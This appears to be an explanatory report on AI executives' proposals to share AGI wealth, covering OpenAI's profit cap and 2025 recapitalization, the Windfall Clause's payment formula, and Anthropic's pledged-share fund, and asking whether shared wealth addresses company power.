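# Promises to share AGI's wealth as AI executives' answer to company power

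## Who gets the money and who makes the decisions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build it. Their leaders expect it to produce enormous wealth, and many of them have said this wealth should reach everyone. Their proposals take several forms. A capped return limits how much an investor can earn and sends the rest elsewhere. A windfall commitment binds a company to give away a set share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Pledged shares are company stock that the owners or the company have promised to use for public benefit. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a variant called universal basic compute, in which everyone receives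 part of an AI system's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to the public budget. In these proposals, the fund would hold AI stock.

The speakers in this debate do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with every cognitive capability of the human mind, according to the interview transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", and Altman often writes about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. These differences matter less for questions about money, because all three have in mind machines that could take over most paid work.

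### The complaint

Critics object that a few companies may come to own the most valuable technology in the economy, and that those companies will then decide how everyone else lives with it. Axios, in *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), described populist politicians, particularly on the left, who expect AI to concentrate wealth and power further in an economy they already consider rigged. Many of the richest men in technology answer with "shared abundance", and reject both slower development and wealth taxes. (Amodei is an exception on taxes. He wants more progressive ones.)

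Gardels argues in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that as machines do more of the producing, income moves from workers to the people who own the machines. The richest tenth of Americans already own 93% of all equities. In *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance*, Digital Watch expects economic power to gather among a small number of developers and infrastructure providers, because advanced AI depends on computing infrastructure, proprietary models and very large collections of data.

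Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, compares the present with the Gilded Age, when John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk's fortune, at roughly $700 billion, passed that before most of AI's economic impact arrived. Amodei then imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on them taking in about $3 trillion a year. If those companies were together worth about $30 trillion, some personal fortunes would run well into the trillions.

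The worry about decisions concerns company power, which is the ability of an AI company and its leaders to make decisions that bind or shape the lives of people who cannot refuse them. Someone whose employer, bank or government relies on one company's model cannot switch to another the way a dissatisfied chatbot customer can. Amodei, who calls it "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say so, ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large datacenters. The companies run datacenters, train the leading models and know best how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. In his view, they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

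### Economic rights and control rights

The two complaints concern different kinds of rights. An economic right is a claim to money from a company or asset, such as dividends or the proceeds of a sale. A control right is the power to decide what a company or its AI does, which can come from votes, board seats, contracts or law.

In a company with 1,000 shares, the founder might hold 100 voting shares and outside investors 900 non-voting shares, with every share earning a $1 dividend. Each year the investors collect $900 and the founder $100, but the founder alone elects the board. If the founder gives the $100 to charity, all of the money goes to other people, but the founder still has all of the votes. If the founder instead swaps 60 voting shares for 60 of the investors' non-voting shares, everyone's dividends stay the same, but the investors now have 60 of the 100 votes and can replace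 the board.

Votes matter this much because corporate law gives only stockholders the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this arrangement and how the company has modified it for itself. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This legal form does not in itself give the public a dividend or a vote.

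Anyone judging a plan to share AI wealth can ask what it pays and, separately, who makes the decisions afterwards, including decisions about the gift itself. In October 2026, the companies proposing such plans had not yet settled who would choose the beneficiaries, according to the Associated Press report *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans...* (ABC News, 2026).

### What the executives say sharing is for

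Executives have offered shared wealth as a remedy for several different problems. The clearest case of a company connecting it to its own position is a 13-page policy paper that OpenAI released on April 6, 2026. The company's global affairs team wrote it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026), which also reported doubts about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas early and exploratory. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), they are meant to avoid a society split between a few AI-enriched elites and a large underclass.

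The paper stands out because OpenAI names itself in a warning, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, that "the economic gains concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". The paper also lists more concentrated power and wealth among the risks, in a line that the education writer Stephen Downes highlights. OpenAI's financial proposal is a public wealth fund through which all citizens would share in the growth that AI brings, and it mainly addresses the concentration of gains. For what it calls "a concentration of wealth and control", in a passage that Gardels reproduces, OpenAI relies on access to AI that is affordable and useful enough to give people real influence at work, in markets and in democratic politics.

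OpenAI's concern about power predates this paper. Its 2018 Charter commits the company to using its influence over AGI to avoid concentrating power, according to a summary in the AI governance database AGORA. In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) described one possible future in which a "small handful of companies" hold power through superintelligence and another in which power is decentralized among people. He preferred the second, and wrote that AI labs should not be the only ones making the key decisions about AI. He discussed shared prosperity under a separate principle, where he proposed new economic models and cheaper computing infrastructure.

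On June 8, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Jakub Pachocki (2026) rejected any future in which a few institutions "control most of the capability and most of the upside". This is Altman's most direct statement joining wealth to control, but he and Pachocki only list the two together and do not claim that spreading the upside would spread the capability. In an August interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...* (2026), he worried that a handful of companies or people would leave nobody else a say. OpenAI has taken the same position as a company, writing in *Introducing AI Futures* that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic architecture of society.

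Amodei goes further than Altman in claiming that money can address concentrated power. His January essay treats concentrated economic power as a separate problem from job loss and from inequality itself. He warns that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy in practice, while ordinary citizens, no longer needed to run the economy, lose the leverage that makes governments listen to them. He suggests that taxes and philanthropy can address job displacement and concentrated economic power "at once", and adds that those leading the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power".

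Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort...*, connects the pledge to fears about concentrated wealth. But in that essay, Amodei first presents the pledge as one of the remedies for job displacement, and he extends those remedies to the problem of power only several paragraphs later. Angelo also quotes Amodei saying in a February 2026 podcast interview that power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

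By June 2026, Amodei was treating lower demand for labor and company power as problems with separate remedies. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers UBI, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, for the case where AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. In discussing company power, he recalls how the East India Company took on some qualities of a state, and he proposes regulation and more separation of power inside AI companies than private firms usually have, without mentioning income support.

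Hassabis speaks mainly about benefits. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on June 18, he said it would be wrong "for just a few people or a few companies" to benefit from AGI, and that society needed concrete answers soon. Asked in the earlier interview about wealth concentrating in few hands, he suggested that pension funds or sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) might buy into all the big AI companies. He looks to other means for control over the technology, including fast-moving regulation and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

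Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, makes the narrowest claim. In a post on April 17, 2026, quoted in full in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he called federal checks large enough to amount to a "universal high income" "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He argues that machines will produce so many goods that the payments will not cause inflation. He does not say in the post who will own or direct the machines. Some of the other statements share Musk's focus on economic disruption. In May 2026 Altman said he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone could handle AI's effect on the economy, and *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he now favors universal basic compute or public wealth funds. This changes what people would receive, but in Knight's account the problem is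 still economic disruption. Anthropic also gave instability for workers as its example when it announced in October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

### The argument in premises

When executives offer shared wealth as an answer to company power, they rely on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. AGI will concentrate wealth in a few companies and in the people who own them.
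2. Concentrated wealth is what makes company power dangerous.
3. Sharing the wealth removes the concentration.
4. Therefore, sharing the wealth answers the danger of company power.

None of the executives makes this argument step by step. Amodei's January essay comes closest, but its wording is more careful than the conclusion above. He writes that taxes and philanthropy "can help to balance the economic scales", which suggests a weaker version in which wealth is one of several sources of the danger and sharing it removes only the part that wealth caused. Musk's proposal doesn't depend on either version, because a check can replace a lost wage whatever happens to company power. It would be unfair to fault him for not solving a problem he did not raise.

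Premise 1 is a forecast about where the profits will go, and Hassabis has given evidence for and against it. He thinks the three or four leading labs are extending their lead, partly because their own AI tools help them build the next generation. He also says that open models, which anyone can download and run, usually trail the frontier by about six months. Cheap near-copies could pass much of the gain to users as lower prices. Capped returns and windfall commitments depend heavily on this forecast because they pay out only if returns or profits become very large.

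Disputes over each scheme's design mostly concern premise 3, that sharing removes the concentration. A monthly payment shares income but leaves ownership unchanged, while a fund that holds stock transfers part of the ownership. The size of the transfer also matters, as does whether anyone can hold the executives to it, because a promise that a company later drops does not reduce the concentration.

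That leaves premise 2, which makes wealth the source of the danger. Amodei's essay describes two ways a company might come to dominate other people. In one, its owners use their money to steer government policy. In the other, the company uses the datacenters, models, and user attention it already has. The debates over voting shares and over who governs the companies depend on how much of the danger comes from each. So does the case for universal basic compute, since its recipients would get a share of the computing power itself, which they could use or sell.

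## Capped returns and windfall commitments

A company loses little at first by promising to share profits that may never arrive. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it limited what its investors could earn and assigned everything above the limit to a nonprofit. It ended this arrangement in October 2025. Researchers at Oxford proposed a similar promise, the Windfall Clause, in which AI companies would sign a contract, before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall, to give away part of their profits.

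### How OpenAI's cap worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take money from investors and give employees something like startup equity, but limited what either group could earn.

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. On that forecast, nearly all the money would have gone to the nonprofit. But if OpenAI had become a very successful company without creating that much value, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing,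 because few investments return 100 times their cost.

OpenAI expected to set lower return caps in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that later backers would have different caps, and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor separately. In 2021, Altman said the cap was in "single digits". The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would grow to about 250-fold in five years and about 620-fold in ten. Because the caps were negotiated privately, outsiders could not calculate how much OpenAI had to earn before the nonprofit received anything.

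The cap limited what investors in OpenAI LP could earn, and separate provisions left them almost no control. The nonprofit's board ran the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on whether to pay investors at all.

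### The board's attempt to use its power

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave almost no detail. They did not need anyone's consent, including Microsoft's, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

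Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been preparing a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that his conduct had not required his removal.

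The directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive, and no court stopped them when they did. But they could not run the company without its staff, who could leave for a richer company with plenty of computing power. The profit cap did not help the board, because a cap takes away only the gains above a very high limit, and employees were worried about gains well below it.

A more favorable reading of the 2019 structure is that this board used it badly. The directors gave staff and investors no explanation they could evaluate, and they had no successor the staff would accept. A board with a documented case and a credible replacement might have kept control. Even so, the power to dismiss a chief executive is weaker in a company that depends on several hundred employees with other job offers.

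### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's leaders later set out to change the structure. Their first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. State law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also reviewed the plan because OpenAI holds charitable assets there. Under pressure from both, OpenAI switched to a plan that kept the nonprofit in control, which The Decoder dates to May 2025.

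OpenAI completed the deal on October 28, 2025. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and removed the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders now own the same type of traditional stock, which rises in value with the company without limit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

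The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. It grants shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is above that threshold, the more it grants. The Foundation's 26% stake, worth $130 billion, implies a company value of $500 billion, so if the number of shares doesn't change, the threshold is about $5 trillion. The warrant partly preserves the idea behind the 2019 cap on returns, since the public gains extra only if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but does not give the formula.

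Taylor (2025), the chairman of the board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a fair point, because under the cap the nonprofit would have been paid after the investors and might have waited decades for its first payment. As a stockholder, it shares in every increase in OpenAI's value, and it can sell stock or borrow against it long before OpenAI earns a windfall. Taylor also announced, without a timetable, an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks.

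### Whether the cap or the stake pays more

Simple algebra shows what the nonprofit gave up and what it gained. Let V be the total that OpenAI pays to all its owners over its lifetime, and let C be the total that investors and employees could receive before reaching their caps. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets V − C if V is larger than C, and otherwise nothing. Under the 2025 arrangement it gets 0.26V. The cap pays more when

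V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C / 0.74.

If C is $1 trillion, the two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion.

| Total paid to owners (V) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off with its stake than it would have been under the return caps if OpenAI is an ordinary success, or even one of the largest companies in the world, but much worse off if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders said it might. At a valuation of $10 trillion, the difference is $6.4 trillion, and the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26% to 90% to close it.

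The comparison assumes that every investor reaches the cap before the nonprofit receives anything, although some would have reached theirs early and others late. It also leaves out the warrant, the value of getting money sooner (which favors the stake), and dilution, the fall in the Foundation's percentage whenever the company issues new shares to others. The $1 trillion figure for C is only an assumption. If the caps had risen by 20% a year, as The Economist reported, C would have grown to about $6.2 trillion after ten years, and the cap would have paid more only above roughly $8.4 trillion.

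The largest simplification is holding V constant. OpenAI says that the new structure lets it raise capital and attract staff, so V may be larger without the cap. For the Foundation's stake to match the $1 trillion that the cap yields in the middle row, V would have to be about $3.8 trillion instead of $2 trillion. Matching the $9 trillion in the last row would require a V of almost $35 trillion. Easier fundraising might produce the first increase but is unlikely to produce the second.

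The cap was also becoming less remote. An investor who had bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, and whose stake had suffered no dilution, would have reached 100 times the purchase price at a valuation of $300 billion. By the time of the recapitalization OpenAI was worth more than that. (What this implies about the reliability of such promises is a separate matter.)

### What the Foundation still controls

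The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than from its 26% economic share. Class N carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them, so the Foundation would still choose the board if OpenAI issued enough new stock to cut its economic share to 10%.

The attorneys general made this control a condition of allowing the deal. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that approval to create stock that votes on directors, except for certain issues of another class of shares. Jennings secured similar commitments in Delaware.

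Both states paid particular attention to safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its research, models and employees.

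These rights are strong on paper but have two weak points. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares. The memorandum also gives California's attorney general no veto over a change that would remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before consenting to such a change, but to block it he would have to rely on his general powers over charities, which he reserved.

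The other weak point is that the Foundation's board, which supervises the company, overlaps with the company's own board. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on both. OpenAI promised that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year, which would still leave six on both. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors on their duties to each body, which may clarify a conflict of interest but still leaves the same person to decide it.

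Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to overrule the head of the business when it dismissed Altman, which weakens Weissman's reasoning. His conclusion holds up better, because the attempt failed within a week and most of the directors who made it lost their seats. The 2025 terms improve on the old ones by spelling out the safety committee's powers and giving two states a continuing role, but they do not change what the staff or a large investor could do in another confrontation.

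### The Foundation's stake in late 2026

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. According to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. It had started that year with about $14 million. The newspaper thought the value had almost certainly risen since, because investors kept raising OpenAI's valuation during 2026.

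The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026. The approved sum is about 0.6% of its assets. American private foundations must generally distribute around 5% of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it.

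One reason for the gap is that the wealth is mostly unsold shares, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out when the stake was worth $130 billion. A stock market listing would make the shares much easier to sell. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing. Selling shares would raise money for grants, and the Foundation would not lose its right to appoint directors by selling alone, because that right comes from its separate Class N shares.

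Critics also doubt that the Foundation acts independently. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead the nonprofit coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The same article reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofit critics as part of litigation over the restructuring. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 over its departure from its nonprofit origins. The litigation had not undone the recapitalization by early December 2026, when press coverage of the tax filing still described the Foundation as holding its stake and its control.

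### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's cap limited what each investor could receive. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a windfall commitment that would apply to a company's profits instead. The paper counts profits before income tax and sets the start of a windfall at annual profits of about 1% of gross world product (the total output of the world economy).

"The Windfall Clause" proposed that companies sign early, while nobody knew who would win. Such a promise costs least when success is unlikely and becomes harder to obtain as success becomes more likely. The paper also treated signing as a test of sincerity, because AI companies had published many ethical principles but few that legally bound them.

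The amount owed would follow a formula much like an income tax. The authors offer these rates as an illustration and expect that better ones exist:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profit within that bracket owed |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The 1% rate was chosen to be close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate to be slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. Tying the brackets to world product keeps ordinary growth from turning an ordinary profit into a "windfall". The small payments in the second bracket give the company practice and also serve a legal purpose, because a company that has paid for several years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

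OpenAI's investors could keep nothing beyond their caps, but a company under the clause would always keep at least half of each further dollar. The authors wanted signatories to have a reason to go on earning. They discuss OpenAI's cap as a possible variant of their formula, and say that it addresses inequality between individuals more directly but would create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend.

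No large AI company has announced signing the clause. OpenAI knew the idea well, since it helped fund the research and O'Keefe's contact address on the report was at OpenAI. Anthropic's rising commitment of shares resembles the clause in some respects, but it is a promise of stock rather than profits.

### What companies would owe

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company whose profits equal 2% of world product. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%. The total is 0.209% of world product, or about a tenth of the company's profits. If world product is $120 trillion, roughly its present size, the company earns $2.4 trillion a year and gives away about $251 billion.

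No company has come near this. By the paper's estimate, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, then had profits above 0.1% of world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, was at about 0.06%.

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, has now passed the clause's threshold of $120 billion in annual profit. Its net income for the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or about 0.22% of world product. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the amount above the threshold, which is about $1.4 billion a year, or around half a percent of its profit. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the clause counts profit before tax. OpenAI was still losing money that autumn, as The Next Web reported,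 and would owe nothing.

So a chip seller could start paying before the companies whose models use its chips, and a clause that only AI developers signed would miss much of the early profit. The formula also counts all of a company's profit, not just the part from AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about $130 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, which would put it close to the same threshold.

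A more serious weakness is that the formula applies to each company separately. In Amodei's scenario from January 2026, the AI industry takes in about $3 trillion a year. If all of that were profit, which is a generous assumption, a single company earning it would owe about $371 billion. Three companies splitting it equally would owe $8.8 billion each, for a total of about $26 billion, or less than 1% of their profits. Their owners could still become trillionaires. The clause works against a single dominant company but does very little about a small group of enormous ones, which is what many critics of the industry expect.

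### The legal argument

Company directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, but O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that directors could still lawfully promise away hundreds of billions of dollars under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there generally defer to directors' business judgment, including on gifts to charity, if the gift is reasonable. In one case, a Delaware court approved a company's gift to a museum without resolving the parties' dispute over whether it amounted to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%.

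A payment under the clause could exceed any such figure. The authors reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signs, and they compare it with stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were reasonable when granted because such a large gain was so unlikely.

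"The Windfall Clause" illustrates how small the expected cost could be with a hypothetical company that has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion each year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the whole stream of payments was worth about $649 million in 2019. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

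This argument weakens as AI companies become more successful. If the same company had a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years' time, the expected cost by the same method would be about $170 billion, some 260 times as much. Directors might still be able to defend a promise of that size, especially in a public benefit corporation, but they could no longer call it cheap. *The Windfall Clause* anticipated this and described the project as time-sensitive.

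According to the paper, courts would hold a company to the promise once it had signed. The organizations due to distribute the money would take on duties in exchange, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. Even without such an exchange, American courts have traditionally favored enforcing promises to charities. A stockholder who sued to block the payments would be asking a court to take away an innocent third party's contractual rights, which courts are very reluctant to do.

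### Objections and replies

A company facing a bill of hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong reason to avoid paying it. It might move its profits to a subsidiary or parent company that had not signed, so the proposal would bind the parent and count the profits of the whole group. It might try to pay everything to stockholders first, but the law allows dividends only out of what remains after a company's debts, and a binding clause creates a debt. It might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the stockholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

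Reinvestment is harder to deal with. A company can hold down its profits for years by spending heavily on research and computing power, and it may grow much more powerful as it does. The paper's main defense is a schedule without sudden jumps in the total owed, so that a company always keeps more money by earning more. This removes the motive for pointless spending, but not for spending that builds the business. The paper also suggests basing the obligation on a company's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering stockholders, though a company might then owe money in a year without profits.

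These safeguards also would not help if the employees who make a company valuable left. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, and a company that had not signed the clause could hire such a team without buying anything.

The clause does not say who would receive the money. The authors treat this as unfinished work and give four tests for a good system of distributing it. The system should do as much good as possible, be accountable for its decisions, have public legitimacy, and be acceptable to the companies. These tests can conflict. The authors suggest that people might elect some of the decision-makers, to give the system legitimacy, and that companies could have some influence over the spending, to win their support. They leave open whether each country should get an equal share or one that depends on population or need.

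Investors might prefer companies that refuse to sign a windfall commitment, because their profits would carry no such obligation, and the most public-spirited companies would then find it harder to raise money. *The Windfall Clause* calls this a valid concern and tentatively suggests paying the obligation in stock and letting the company sell new shares that rank ahead of the donated ones. But if the new investors rank first, the recipients get less, and if they don't, the new investors will pay less for their shares. The better reply is that early signatories would gain goodwill from customers, employees and governments immediately, and would pay only much later, if at all. It is hard to say whether that is enough for a company competing for tens of billions of dollars in capital, but the absence of signatories suggests that it is not.

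Some critics ask why governments should not simply tax the windfall. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, that taxation "might be overall preferable". They defend the clause on the grounds that a few companies could adopt it without waiting for a political majority. They also point out that a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, while a clause could send money anywhere. A worker in Kenya who loses a job to an American company's AI, for example, has no claim on American tax revenue.

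### Who would control the AI

The authors acknowledge that the clause distributes profits from AI "but does not distribute control of it", and that this risks worsening an imbalance of power between the companies that have the technology and everyone else. Paying in stock would not change this, because they recommend non-voting shares to avoid legal problems. They sympathize with people who want a say in how companies use such a powerful tool, but leave the question for later work. Work in this field commonly separates profits from control: *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as only one of several things people mean by democratizing AI.

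The clause could still affect control indirectly, and in either direction. The authors argue that it would leave a dominant company and its stockholders with less money for lobbying, and so make the company easier to regulate. This is the weaker version of the claim that shared wealth answers company power, and it is plausible. But under the illustrative rates, a company earning 2% of world product would keep about 90% of its profit before tax, or more than $2 trillion a year, and would have little need to cut its spending on lobbying.

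"The Windfall Clause" also lists reduced political risk among the benefits to companies. It expects governments to be less likely to seize or heavily tax a company that has promised to share its windfall, and suggests that people who expect to receive money may press their governments to leave the company alone. If this is right, the promise would help the company's owners keep control. The paper gives the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

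## Pledged shares and who votes them

A company or founder can give away stock without waiting for a windfall, and the recipient can sell the shares at once or hold them while the company grows. Most shares carry votes, so the gift could also transfer some control. The OpenAI Foundation's stake comes with power over the company, through a separate class of shares. Anthropic instead gave its Public Benefit Fund stock that has no vote on ordinary company business. It announced the fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its first public sale of shares.

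### The first 5%

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares, "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later it filed its S-1, the US registration document for selling shares to the public, and reported that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offering price.

It is unclear whether stockholders approved the plan. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the two documents, found no mention of a vote in the S-1. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese account of the final prospectus of November 19, reports that the contribution was completed and also mentions no vote. Stockholders may still have approved the plan, because Delaware law lets them do so by written consent without a meeting, and a private company can quickly collect consents from a few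 large holders.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Many American charities are instead 501(c)(3) organizations, which are tax-exempt but restricted in how they can spend their money. Anthropic said it chose an LLC so that it could move between forms of giving, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations".

One result is that the shares have not yet left the company. If a business has 100 shares and its own subsidiary holds five, the owners of the other 95 still own the whole business, because they also own the subsidiary. They give something up only when the subsidiary donates its five shares, or sells them and gives away the money. Anthropic's accounts treat the fund's shares the same way. According to the S-1, as quoted by Token Runner, the shares are "legally outstanding" but do not count as outstanding for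 accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them.

Dividends would not change this, since a dividend to a wholly owned subsidiary stays within the group. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not expect any, and part of his close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is headed "There Will Be No Dividends". The fund will therefore probably have to give away stock or sell it. By late November it had not announced a timetable for either.

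Anthropic also promised that the fund's stock would not pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. This promise covers only the Anthropic equity inside the LLC, so the company can still spend its own money on politics. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. According to Token Runner, the S-1 does not repeat the lobbying promise.

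### How the stake can grow

The fund can receive more stock as Anthropic becomes more valuable. Under the October announcement, the board may choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above "a set baseline". This wording can be read in two ways, with very different results.

Suppose Anthropic's value triples. If the milestones are evenly spaced, each half the starting value above the last, the company passes four of them, at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times its starting value. Four additions of 2% take the fund from 5% to 13%. If each milestone is instead 50% above the previous one, they fall at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the starting value. The company then passes only the first two, and the fund reaches 9%.

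The final prospectus settles the matter in favor of compounding steps, and uses the share price rather than the company's total value. The baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. If the share price is m times the offering price, the number of steps is the largest whole number n for which 1.5ⁿ is no greater than m. The gap between the two readings widens quickly:

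| Share price, as a multiple of $83 | Fund's maximum with equal steps | Fund's maximum under the actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
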